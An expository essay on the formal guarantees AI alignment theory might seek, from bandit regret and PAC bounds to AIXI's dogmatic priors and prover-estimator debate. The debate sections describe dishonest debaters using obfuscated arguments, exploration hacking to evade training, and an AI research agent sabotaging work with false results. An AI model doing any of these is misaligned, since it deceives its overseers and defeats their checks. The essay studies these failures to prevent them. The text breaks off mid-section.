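# What Kind of Formal Guarantee Should AI Alignment Research Seek?

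## What a formal guarantee says

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Most of their work is experimental, and involves training a model and testing it for failures. A smaller part is mathematical and aims for a formal guarantee, which is a theorem that a procedure meets a stated standard whenever stated assumptions hold. A developer could use such a theorem to know something about a system's behaviour before the system acts.

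The tools come mostly from statistics and from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Both fields have many kinds of guarantees. Some apply as the amount of data approaches infinity. Others quantify the loss a learner incurs while learning, or limit the harm it may do at any moment. Alignment theorists disagree about which kind is worth proving, and the disagreement matters in practice. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), online training, in which a system keeps learning from the inputs it meets, gives only an average-case guarantee. Single errors could still occur, and in medicine or law one error could do substantial harm.

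### Agents, environments and regret

An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the example of a patient's vital signs as the state and the choice of a treatment as the action. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps states to actions. If the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on earlier ones, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a starting state s₀, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1.

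Suppose an agent can handle each customer request with either an old procedure or a new one. A request ends in harm, such as a payment to the wrong account, with probability p under the old procedure and q under the new one, independently of other requests. Nobody knows p or q. The reward is 1 if a request ends without harm and 0 otherwise. Theorists call this MDP, which has one state and two actions, a two-armed bandit. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the same model for news headlines, advertisements and medical trials. The difficulty already arises in this small case because the agent sees only the outcome of the procedure it used.

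Regret is the reward a benchmark policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Here the natural benchmark always uses the better procedure. Counting each request at its harm rate, which takes luck out of the comparison, regret after n requests is

Reg(n) = (sum of the harm rates of the procedures used) − n · min(p, q).

Suppose p = 0.02 and q = 0.01, and the agent uses the old procedure for 300 of its first 1,000 requests. Its regret is 300 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 3 harms. When regret grows more slowly than n, regret per request goes to zero, and theorists call the regret sublinear and the agent no-regret. The term "no-regret" is slightly misleading, since total regret may keep growing forever. For tasks without a fixed end, many papers multiply a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, and compare the discounted sums instead. *Delegative Reinforcement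 Learning*, by the alignment theorist Kosoy (2019), does this.

The agent starts with a hypothesis class H, the set of environments it considers, rather than with the true MDP. It often also has a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data come in. In the example, H might contain all pairs (p, q) with both numbers between 0 and 1, and the prior might treat every pair as equally likely. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment μ is in H (μ ∈ H). It fails here if the harm rates drift as the customers change, because then no fixed pair describes the environment. Steier warns that a bound applied where realizability fails "can produce misleading confidence".

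Traps matter a great deal for alignment. A trap is a state in which the agent has permanently lost long-run reward. In Kosoy's example, an agent in state s₁ earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and earns 0 forever, whatever it does, so its regret grows by 1 at every later step. The two-procedure example has no traps, because a botched request doesn't affect the next one. It would have one if a single wrong payment led the bank to close the account permanently. Ordinary learners fail when there are traps because they find out what an action does by trying it.

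### The four slots

A guarantee about an agent like this must specify the assumptions about the world, the benchmark, the sense in which the result holds, and when it holds.

The assumptions may be as weak as that every reward lies between 0 and 1, or as strong as realizability and the absence of traps combined. The agent's benchmark may be the best policy for the true environment, or only whatever policy people were using before.

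The sense of a result takes more care. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, set out the usual forms side by side. For some function F, a regret bound may take any of these shapes:

- on average: E[Reg(n)] ≤ F(n);
- with high probability at a given n: Pr(Reg(n) > F(n)) ≤ δ;
- with high probability at all times together: Pr(there is an n with Reg(n) > F(n)) ≤ δ.

The last two differ because a 5% chance of failure at each n still allows near-certain failure at some n. A result that holds in every case, with no exceptional runs, is stronger than all of these.

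An average must also specify what it is taken over. The average above is over chance events in one environment. Kosoy's theorem also averages over environments, using a prior that gives N hypotheses equal weight. Because regret against the best policy is never negative, a bound of B on this average implies a bound of N × B for each hypothesis. That worst-case bound is tolerable when there are ten hypotheses, but far too weak when there are a billion.

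Guarantees also differ in when they hold, which may be in the limit, by step n, or at every step. Limit results differ in which quantity grows. In consistency results, it is the amount of data. In Kosoy's result, it is the planning horizon, as γ approaches 1. Kosoy's algorithm needs fresh settings for each γ, so the limit describes a series of agents with ever longer horizons, not a single agent running for longer. The difference between "by step n" and "at every step" matters too. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. A guarantee that the algorithm will make up any shortfall by the end of year five would not stop the company from running out of cash in year one.

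For the two-procedure agent, four typical guarantees fill the slots as follows.

| Guarantee | Assumptions | Benchmark | Sense | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Fixed rates, independent requests, endless trials of both procedures | The true rates p and q | With probability approaching 1 | In the limit of unlimited observations |
| Finite-sample bound | Fixed rate, independent requests, n chosen in advance | The true rate, to within ε | With probability at least 1 − δ | At n observations |
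| Regret bound | Each request costs between 0 and 1 | The better single procedure | On average over runs | By request n |
| Safety constraint | Fixed rates, the old one known | The old procedure's rate plus a margin | With probability at least 1 − δ | At every request |

### Consistency, pointwise and uniform

Suppose the agent alternates between the two procedures forever, and estimates the harm rates p and q by dividing the number of harms under each procedure by the number of times it was tried. These estimates, p̂ and q̂, are consistent by the law of large numbers, which means that for every p and q they converge to the true rates as the number of trials grows without limit. If p and q differ, the agent will eventually rank the two procedures correctly and keep doing so.

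This implies nothing about the first thousand requests, because the limit would be the same if the agent threw away its first thousand observations, or its first million.

Under a *pointwise* guarantee, for every environment there is a time N after which the chance of error stays below δ. Under a *uniform* guarantee, the same N works for every environment. The pointwise N may depend on the environment, which is unknown, so we may not be able to tell how long to wait. Santhanam, Anantharam and colleagues (2014) point out in *Data derived weak universal compression* that even when an estimator is consistent, it may be unclear how well it is doing at any sample size.

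If the two procedures' harm rates differ by 0.1, 877 trials of each are enough for the agent to rank them correctly with 95% probability. The same calculation gives 87,641 trials of each for a difference of 0.01, and about 8.8 million for a difference of 0.001. The agent's ranking is pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent, because no single number of trials is enough for all pairs of rates. At any fixed n, some rates are so close together that the ranking is little better than chance.

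The same thing happens with statistical tests. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) describes how a test can respect its error limit pointwise even though, at every sample size, some distribution pushes its error rate above the limit. The paper adds that the distinction is largely technical in many econometric applications, since reasonable extra assumptions turn pointwise validity into uniform validity. Similarly, if we assume that the rates in the ranking differ by at least 0.01, 87,641 trials of each procedure are enough for every remaining pair.

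The other way to get uniformity is to weaken the benchmark. If the benchmark is "a procedure at most 0.01 worse than the better one", 87,641 trials of each are again enough for all pairs, this time with no assumption about the gap. A result of this form is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. It means that after a stated amount of data, the learner's choice is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. PAC guarantees are stronger than pointwise ones. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) gives a short proof that, for learning probability distributions, PAC learnability implies pointwise consistency. The proof works by running stricter and stricter PAC learners as the data allow. The converse fails in general, as the ranking problem illustrates.

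### A bound at a stated sample size

The numbers above come from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For n independent observations of an event with probability p,

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To be wrong by ε or more with probability at most δ, it is enough that the right-hand side is no larger than δ. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), the form in which *MCPA* (2019), a paper on estimating how often runs of a program have some property, uses it. For a harm rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so

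n ≥ ln(40)/0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4,

or 18,445 observations. That is for one procedure. To have both rates to within 0.01 with 95% confidence jointly, one splits δ between them and needs 21,911 observations of each.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles n, to 38,005, while halving ε quadruples it. Because p does not appear in the bound, it holds for every value of p, but this generality can require more observations than necessary. For a procedure that rarely does harm, inequalities that take the variance into account need fewer.

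After a thousand requests, 500 for each procedure, the same formula gives an accuracy of about 0.061 for each rate. If the agent sees 10 harms in 500 trials of the new procedure, it estimates a rate of 2%, but the true rate could still be 8%. The theorem limits only the error of the estimate, not the harm the agent does while collecting the data. If a procedure has a harm rate of 5%, 18,445 trials would cause about 922 harms, and the guarantee would still hold. Slivkins calls the performance during the exploration phase "terrible" for an algorithm that first explores and then chooses.

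Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the number of observations does not depend on the results, and a learning agent tends to violate this assumption. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that tries an option twice and tries it a third time only if both results were bad. The number of trials then depends on the outcomes, so the plain inequality does not apply, and a proof has to cover all possible numbers of trials at once.

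### A regret bound

Regret measures what the agent loses while it learns. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove a regret bound with explicit constants for Exp3, an algorithm that chooses at random and shifts its probabilities towards options with low estimated losses. With K options and n rounds known in advance, its expected excess loss over the best single option is at most √(2nK ln K). For two procedures and a thousand requests, the bound is about 53 extra harms. If the algorithm does not know n in advance, a larger constant raises the bound to about 74.

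The assumptions are weak, since the harm rates need not be fixed and the bound holds even if an adversary sets the losses. The bound also covers the first thousand requests directly, unlike the previous two guarantees. But 53 extra harms in a thousand requests is a lot. If the better procedure has a harm rate of 1%, it would cause 10 harms on average, and the bound allows 63. If the two rates differ by five percentage points or less, an agent that always used the worse procedure would still satisfy the bound, because it would cause at most 50 extra harms on average. The bound is stronger over longer stretches. Over a million requests, it allows about 1,665 extra harms, or 0.17 per hundred requests.

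Dann and colleagues observe that a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many slight ones. In drug treatment, this is the difference between rare, grave complications and frequent, minor side effects. An expected value can also hide large differences between runs. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) notes that an algorithm with minimal expected regret may be unacceptable in practice if its variance is high enough, and that researchers often use high-probability bounds for this reason.

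### A safety constraint

A safety-constrained guarantee bounds the chance or amount of harm, however well the agent performs. Wu and colleagues take a default option with mean reward μ₀ and require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean rewards of the options chosen up to step t total at least (1 − α)μ₀t for every t. For example, α = 0.1 describes a company that can lose at most 10% of its revenue relative to the default.

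It matters whether a guarantee is stated in terms of success or harm. Suppose long records show that the old procedure has a harm rate of 2%, so 98% of requests go well. Keeping 90% of that success rate still allows a harm rate of 11.8%, nearly six times the old one. A designer who cares about harm would do better to limit it directly, for instance by requiring that, for every t, the harm rates of the procedures used on the first t requests add up to at most 0.03t.

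The agent can meet this constraint by building up an allowance before it explores. Each use of the old procedure adds 0.01 to the allowance. As far as anyone knows, one use of the new procedure might cause a full harm, so the agent has to handle 97 requests the old way before it tries the new one once. If it keeps assuming the worst, it can use the new procedure ten times in the first thousand requests. This policy always meets the constraint, not just with high probability. Wu and colleagues' algorithm can explore more freely because it tightens its bounds on the untried options as results come in, but in exchange it accepts a failure probability δ.

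The constraint caps expected harms at 30 over the first thousand requests, and proportionally at every earlier point. Bad luck may push the actual number higher. More seriously, the constraint doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything. An agent that never uses the new procedure satisfies it, and if the new procedure's harm rate is 0.1%, that agent causes about 20 harms in a thousand requests, when the new procedure would have caused about one.

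### The choice between them

Some of these guarantees can be combined, but not all. Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small ε on every two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. A PAC bound in their sense caps the number of times the agent is more than ε worse than the best. An agent that gives up on the new procedure after finitely many trials may have been misled by an unlucky start, and if the new procedure was better, its regret then grows with every request. To keep expected regret sublinear, the agent has to keep trying both procedures forever, and each trial of one that is more than ε worse counts against the PAC bound. The conflict disappears if the regret bound only has to hold with high probability, so changing one slot can decide whether a theorem is possible.

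The two-procedure agent is also an easy case, because its mistakes never spoil its later options and its model of the world is correct. An agent that runs a laboratory or manages a power grid has neither advantage. AISI asks for an algorithm whose regret stays sublinear even when the environment contains traps and lies outside the hypothesis class, and lists this among the questions on which it knows of no prior work. Other theorists would start with a guarantee that holds in the limit, one that holds at a stated sample size, or one that caps harm. Which of these guarantees should alignment theory try to prove about an agent that acts in the world?

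## The case for guarantees in the limit

Some theorists would start with guarantees that hold in the limit. Two research communities take this approach and call their results asymptotic, but they let different quantities grow. The older work considers one agent acting forever in an unknown environment, and its theorems describe how the agent behaves as the number of steps grows. The newer work considers a developer who collects better human data, trains for longer and uses a larger network, and its theorems describe the system that results as these resources grow. The difference matters for safety because an agent of the older kind makes its mistakes in the world while it converges, whereas a trained system can make most of them before anyone relies on it.

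### A Bayesian agent that never explores

The older work grew out of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every environment that a program could simulate. Its prior gives an environment ν a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that produces ν, so simpler environments get more weight. At each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under this mixture. AIXI is uncomputable, but it looked like a good standard for agents that computers can run. Realizability required only that the true environment be computable, and researchers generally assumed that a Bayesian agent would explore about as much as it should.

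The weak point is the prior, which depends on the choice of programming language because program lengths differ between languages. An agent that only predicts a sequence loses little from a bad choice, because changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

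"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs, for any computable policy π and small number ε, a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI follows π as long as π's expected value, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above ε. The construction adds one environment, ν, to an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ. The added environment behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from π. The prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε.

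As long as the agent follows π, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift belief from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, the agent permanently keeps 99% of its belief on ν. It can then expect at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01, from departing from π, so it stays with π if it expects more than 0.01 from following it.

The agent with two procedures for customer requests can fail in the same way. Let π be "always use the old procedure", which goes well 98% of the time, and let the prior put 99% probability on the hypothesis that a single use of the new procedure ends all reward. The agent never tries the new procedure, and it learns nothing about it from another million requests under the old one. The failure does not come from a wrong model class, since the agent's hypothesis class may well contain the true harm rates. Leike and Hutter give a starker case,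 in which AIXI predicts bits and earns a reward for each correct one. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, when coin flips would get half.

Such a prior is hard to rule out, even if nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages in their proofs are unnatural, but they point out that no one has managed to define a natural one. Requiring that the language be easy to translate into some reference language still leaves the reference language to be chosen. Their result applies to Bayesian agents generally, not just to AIXI. The underlying difficulty is that an agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows much, so it never corrects what its prior got wrong about the actions it avoids.

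### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Since the prior can do so much damage, theorists wanted a standard of good behaviour that does not depend on it. The obvious candidate, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, does depend on it, because it is an agent's average value over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the agent and the measure use different priors. A policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum under a suitable prior.

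Pareto optimality uses no prior. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class includes all computable environments.

To prove this, suppose some policy π̃ does at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must differ, so there is a first history h at which π takes some action a and π̃ takes another. A "buddy environment" for π reproduces h, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is a and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does strictly better than π̃, which contradicts the assumption. The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one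 action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to policies that choose at random.

Pareto optimality rules out little even in a much smaller class. If the class contains only pairs of fixed harm rates, "always use the old procedure" is still Pareto optimal, because any policy that sometimes uses the new procedure does worse whenever the new one is more harmful.

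Leike also considered the other candidates. Theorists cannot require an agent to follow the best policy for the true environment from the start, because the agent would have to know the environment in advance. They also cannot require sublinear regret in every environment, because the agent may fall into a trap. Leike concluded that asymptotic optimality is the only nontrivial, objective criterion for the general problem. It is demanding enough to exclude AIXI, which stops exploring too early in some environments, and it does not depend on the choice of prior. The best argument in the older work for guarantees in the limit is that theorists who assume almost nothing about the world can prove little else.

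### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions. Let h_t be the history that policy π has produced by step t in environment μ. Let V^π(h_t) be the discounted reward that π can expect from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(h_t) be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. Then π is

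- *strongly* asymptotically optimal if V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, for every μ in the class;
- *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) over the first n steps goes to 0 as n → ∞, for every μ in the class.

An agent that makes a serious but recoverable blunder at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever can be weakly optimal, because it makes only 20 blunders in its first million steps and the proportion keeps falling. It is not strongly optimal, because the blunders never stop. Both guarantees are pointwise, and neither limits the errors made before the limit is reached. Hodges' estimator is a known example in statistics of how excellent limiting behaviour can coexist with large errors at every finite sample size.

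Lattimore and Hutter's first results were mostly negative. Suppose the action "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", say after step T. But there is another computable environment that is identical up to step T and in which a long enough run of "down" after that unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same rewards in both environments, so it never finds the better option and stays at least ¼ below the optimal value forever. A computable, deterministic agent can't be even weakly optimal, because an environment can compute the agent's next action and reward only the alternative. Lattimore and Hutter did find a weakly optimal policy for ordinary discounting, which explores in bursts of growing length, but no computer can run it.

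The argument about "up" and "down" needs a step T after which exploration is over, and an agent that randomises may have no such step. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often even though the probability goes to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this to obtain strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, including random ones, for agents that do not become more and more farsighted. Its agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length and follows one with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. Inq's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible in 2015, but that is true only of agents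 that do not randomise.

Both definitions compare the agent's policy with the best possible one from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), itself a paper on asymptotic optimality, raises a severe objection along these lines by proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. The guarantee is much better when the environment lets agents recover from mistakes. Leike proved that asymptotic optimality then implies sublinear regret, under minor conditions on discounting.

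### Safety for a whole lifetime

These results concern reward. In 2019 Michael Cohen, one of Inq's designers, raised the same question about safety, asking whether designers can aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety. He had recently shown, under a few assumptions, that a certain agent becomes "benign" in the limit with probability 1, but he would have preferred an agent that is safe for its entire lifetime.

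Cohen's reason for doubt involved cosmic rays, which occasionally flip bits in computer memory. Suppose an agent learns human values perfectly from evidence. Because it can learn almost any values, some finite sequence of observations would convince it that people are better off dead, and cosmic rays could flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence into its memory. The probability is tiny but not zero, so no one can prove that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Cohen suggested that the argument doesn't apply in the limit, because the long-run share of flipped bits settles at a very low rate that a competent learner can allow for. He said he was willing to take the risk of cosmic rays, but they made it harder to say what kind of theorem to look for.

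The escape in the limit requires the agent's record of evidence to keep growing. If the agent had a fixed amount of memory, the fatal pattern would have the same small chance of occurring every year, and would almost surely occur over unlimited time. With a growing record, if the pattern has to corrupt a fixed share of it, the chance of so many flips shrinks very quickly.

One person replied that a PAC guarantee would be stronger than asymptotic safety, and expected such guarantees to be available for MDPs but probably not for general environments. Another reply cited Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent that is unsure whether an action is safe lets a mentor choose. It has a regret bound as well as a result in the limit. To go beyond finite MDPs, one could assume that the agent can always get back to a good course within a reasonable time. Someone objected that such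 recovery is usually impossible in reality. The answer was that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption may hold approximately.

The cosmic-ray argument is valid, but it rules out only a failure probability of exactly zero. It leaves open a proof that the probability of disaster over the agent's lifetime is below one in a billion, and most people would prefer such a proof to one about the limit. The obstacle is that any explicit bound is hard to prove while assuming so little about the environment.

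### Guarantees as resources grow

The newer work starts from systems that developers actually train. In May 2025 the alignment team at UK AISI published an agenda that relies on asymptotic guarantees in a different sense. These are proofs that a system will meet some specification if its training process gets enough resources, such as human data quality, training time and network capacity. The team would combine each proof with theoretical and experimental evidence that training converges.

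It argues that tests on current models may be too weak to establish that later systems are safe, and that full formal verification may be too hard to achieve. A theorem about which behaviour training rewards is a middle option. It does not require analysing a network's internals, and it may still hold when models become more capable, while a test result might not.

The team chose honesty as its first specification. A deceptive system could hide the information people need to keep it safe, whereas people could ask an honest one whether a proposed action would do harm. The team also expects honesty to be easier to define and check than other parts of alignment. The first training method it studied was debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges.

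*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large code change that no human reviewer could check line by line. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, the second disputes one of the steps, and the argument narrows until the human has to settle only a small factual question, such as which version of a library is in use. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited computing power can use debate to reach correct answers to problems far too large to check directly.

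Real debaters have limited computing power, which makes possible what researchers call obfuscated arguments. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater asserts that x is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x is not prime. The dishonest debater then divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but it can't say which without factoring x, and no one knows how to do that efficiently. So the honest debater loses an argument that both sides know it should win. Obfuscated arguments also arose unprompted in earlier debate experiments. More training would not help, because the rules of the game reward the dishonest strategy. This case shows most clearly why studying the limit is useful, which is that it separates the flaws that extra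 resources would fix from those that would remain.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues remedy this by changing the second debater's task. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into q subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to assign probabilities to the subclaims, not find the false one. Alice then states whether Bob's previous estimate was too high or too low, earns a reward if his new probabilities support her statement, and picks the subclaim on which to continue. After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise at every level.

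Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% probability of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, he is off by at most about 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's errors, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

An honest Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim "most studies find that it works" is stable with ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10. Their main theorem has two halves:

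- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs more computation as η gets smaller, but only in proportion to 1/η².

The second half does not require stability, so an unstable argument reduces usefulness but not safety. Alice will lose with some true arguments, but she cannot do well by being wrong. It follows that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε when both players are close to an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. This assumes that she can answer all the subclaims and that her argument is stable, though each condition may fail on a fraction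 ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.

These conditions are strict. With ρ = 4, a depth of five levels and ε = 0.01, which gives 95% correct answers, ρ^(d+1) is 4,096, and each of the two assumptions can fail on only about one question in 410,000. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor 1/η² of about 1.7 × 10¹¹ and another that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level. These figures come from a proof technique, so an actual debate may need far less, but the resources a theorem requires can be very large even when it states them explicitly.

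The current version of the paper, from July 2026, also corrects an earlier preprint, whose main theorem was wrong because the preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's six authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found the error and repaired the proof with the definition above.

### The debate safety case

A theorem about equilibria is only one part of an argument that a particular system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what else the argument would need. In its example, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for instance with false results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for about twelve hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company would have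 to defend four claims.

The argument requires that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, meaning that it has reached an approximate global equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good strategy for Bob exists by using a theoretical optimisation procedure, but each step uses the true answers, which only exponential computation could supply. Nobody can run the procedure, and the proof does not show that ordinary training would find the strategy. A model might also engage in exploration hacking, avoiding certain well-rewarded strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, such as training one debater further while the other's policy stays fixed, but they know of no robust method. In principle, the theorem lets a developer tell from Alice's payoff whether training has succeeded, but a high payoff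 is weak evidence of success if Bob has not been playing well.

The game rewards correct answers, so in any approximate equilibrium the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. To defend this claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impossibly large computation that works through every argument and counterargument and has a human judge each final point. The defence requires showing that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation and that the computation's answers are mostly true. The second part depends on the human judges, whose random errors should average out over training, but whose shared biases would not. A debater might also use a term in different senses in different subclaims, which might go unnoticed because only one branch reaches a judge.

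The system stays about as accurate in use as it was in training. The company would support this by continuing to train the system on the questions it receives, again using debate to provide the reward.

Buhl and colleagues argue that correct answers most of the time are enough for safety when a few errors could not be catastrophic, because sabotage would then take many bad actions within one session, more than the error rate allows. They assume the worst about every remaining error, since a capable model might choose where its errors fall. In terms of regret, if no single decision can lose more than L, and k steps pass between rounds of retraining, the total loss over T steps is of the order of Lk√T + Lε′T. The first term becomes negligible per step as T grows, but a system with a fixed error rate keeps losing up to about Lε′ per step indefinitely, which is acceptable only if L is small.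 Buhl and colleagues say that L is probably too large for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but they hope that a more cautious deployment could still help researchers prepare for them.

They say the argument is not strong with current techniques. Even so, the sketch makes the case for limit theorems more concrete, because it shows which parts a theorem could settle and which it could not. A proof could support the claim about what the game rewards, but the claim that training has reached equilibrium is largely about neural networks.

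### Theorems without proofs about networks

In 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, to found a nonprofit called Resolution, initially named Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who both worked on the debate safety case. The founders want reasons for confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it, and they do not expect the experimental programmes at AI companies to provide those reasons.

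Resolution defines an asymptotic guarantee much as AISI does. A training method should converge to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as quantities such as training time and the amount of data become large enough. The founders observe that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks or other learners that could plausibly reach human-level intelligence, and they do not aim to prove them for neural networks. They will make assumptions about training, prove theorems under them, and use experiments to bring actual training as close as possible to the theorems' conditions, even if those conditions never strictly hold.

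A sceptic could say that this gives up the main advantage of a proof, since a theorem with false assumptions guarantees nothing about the system at hand. Resolution's founders partly accept this. They call their theories "toy" and expect that experiments could always add to the confidence a proof provides. They also recognise that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria, which is one reason they want debate theorists and learning theorists in the same organisation.

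They mainly want theory to filter out bad methods. They plan to automate much of their research with AI, and automated research can produce a lot of apparent progress that isn't real. An experiment on one model may succeed for reasons that don't carry over to the next, whereas a failed proof can expose a flaw in the method itself, as the primality example did for the original form of debate. This is a good reason to study the limit, since a method that fails with unlimited resources is not worth scaling up. But a theorem that a method succeeds in the limit does not alone guarantee that it will work well with the resources a developer has, or show how badly it might do.

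## The case for regret bounds

Unlike a limit theorem, a regret bound caps how much an agent has lost by step T. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at CORAL, has argued for years that alignment theory should aim for such bounds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from the question of what it means to learn something.

### Learning as optimal behaviour

Kosoy defines an agent as having learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. If the new procedure for customer requests is safer than the old one, an agent that has learned this uses the new procedure, whatever its internal workings. So an agent has learned which of several hypotheses is true when it behaves optimally in the true environment. Statisticians call a guarantee of such learning frequentist, because it must hold for each environment in the class separately, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent only has to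 do well on average over its prior.

AIXI with a dogmatic prior is Bayes-optimal by definition, but it may avoid the new procedure forever and so never learn, in Kosoy's sense, that the procedure is safe. Kosoy objects to judging an agent by its average performance because we live in only one universe. Good average results across a large ensemble of possible universes give no clear reason to expect good results in ours, which is probably not even in the ensemble.

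Kosoy also appeals to evolution. Natural selection shaped people for gathering berries and running from lions, but they can also write code and design rockets. This hints that intelligent agents have some guarantee that holds across very different environments. The hint is fairly weak, because evolution may have found a prior that suits the physics of our world, and such a prior would help with rockets too. The argument from the meaning of "learning" is better, since it does not depend on any facts about brains.

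Regret bounds also take learning speed into account. Developers who expect an AI to learn human values need to know that it will get enough information to do so in a practical amount of time.

### Reading the bound

The standard regret bound has the form

Reg(T) ≤ C√T,

where C depends on the problem but not on T. Dividing by T gives an average loss of at most C/√T per step, so the average is certain to be below ε once T reaches (C/ε)². For Exp3 with two procedures, C is about 1.67. To get the average down to one extra harm per hundred requests takes at most 27,726 requests, and to get it down to one per thousand takes about 2.8 million. Each tenfold improvement costs a hundred times as much experience.

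A better algorithm can lower C but cannot remove the square root. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) cites a standard lower bound which implies that, for every algorithm, some pair of fixed harm rates leads to at least √(2T)/20 extra harms on average. Over a million requests, this minimum is about 71 extra harms, while Exp3's bound allows 1,665. The difficult pairs are again those with nearly equal rates. For any fixed pair, some algorithms do far better in the long run because their regret grows only as the logarithm of T.

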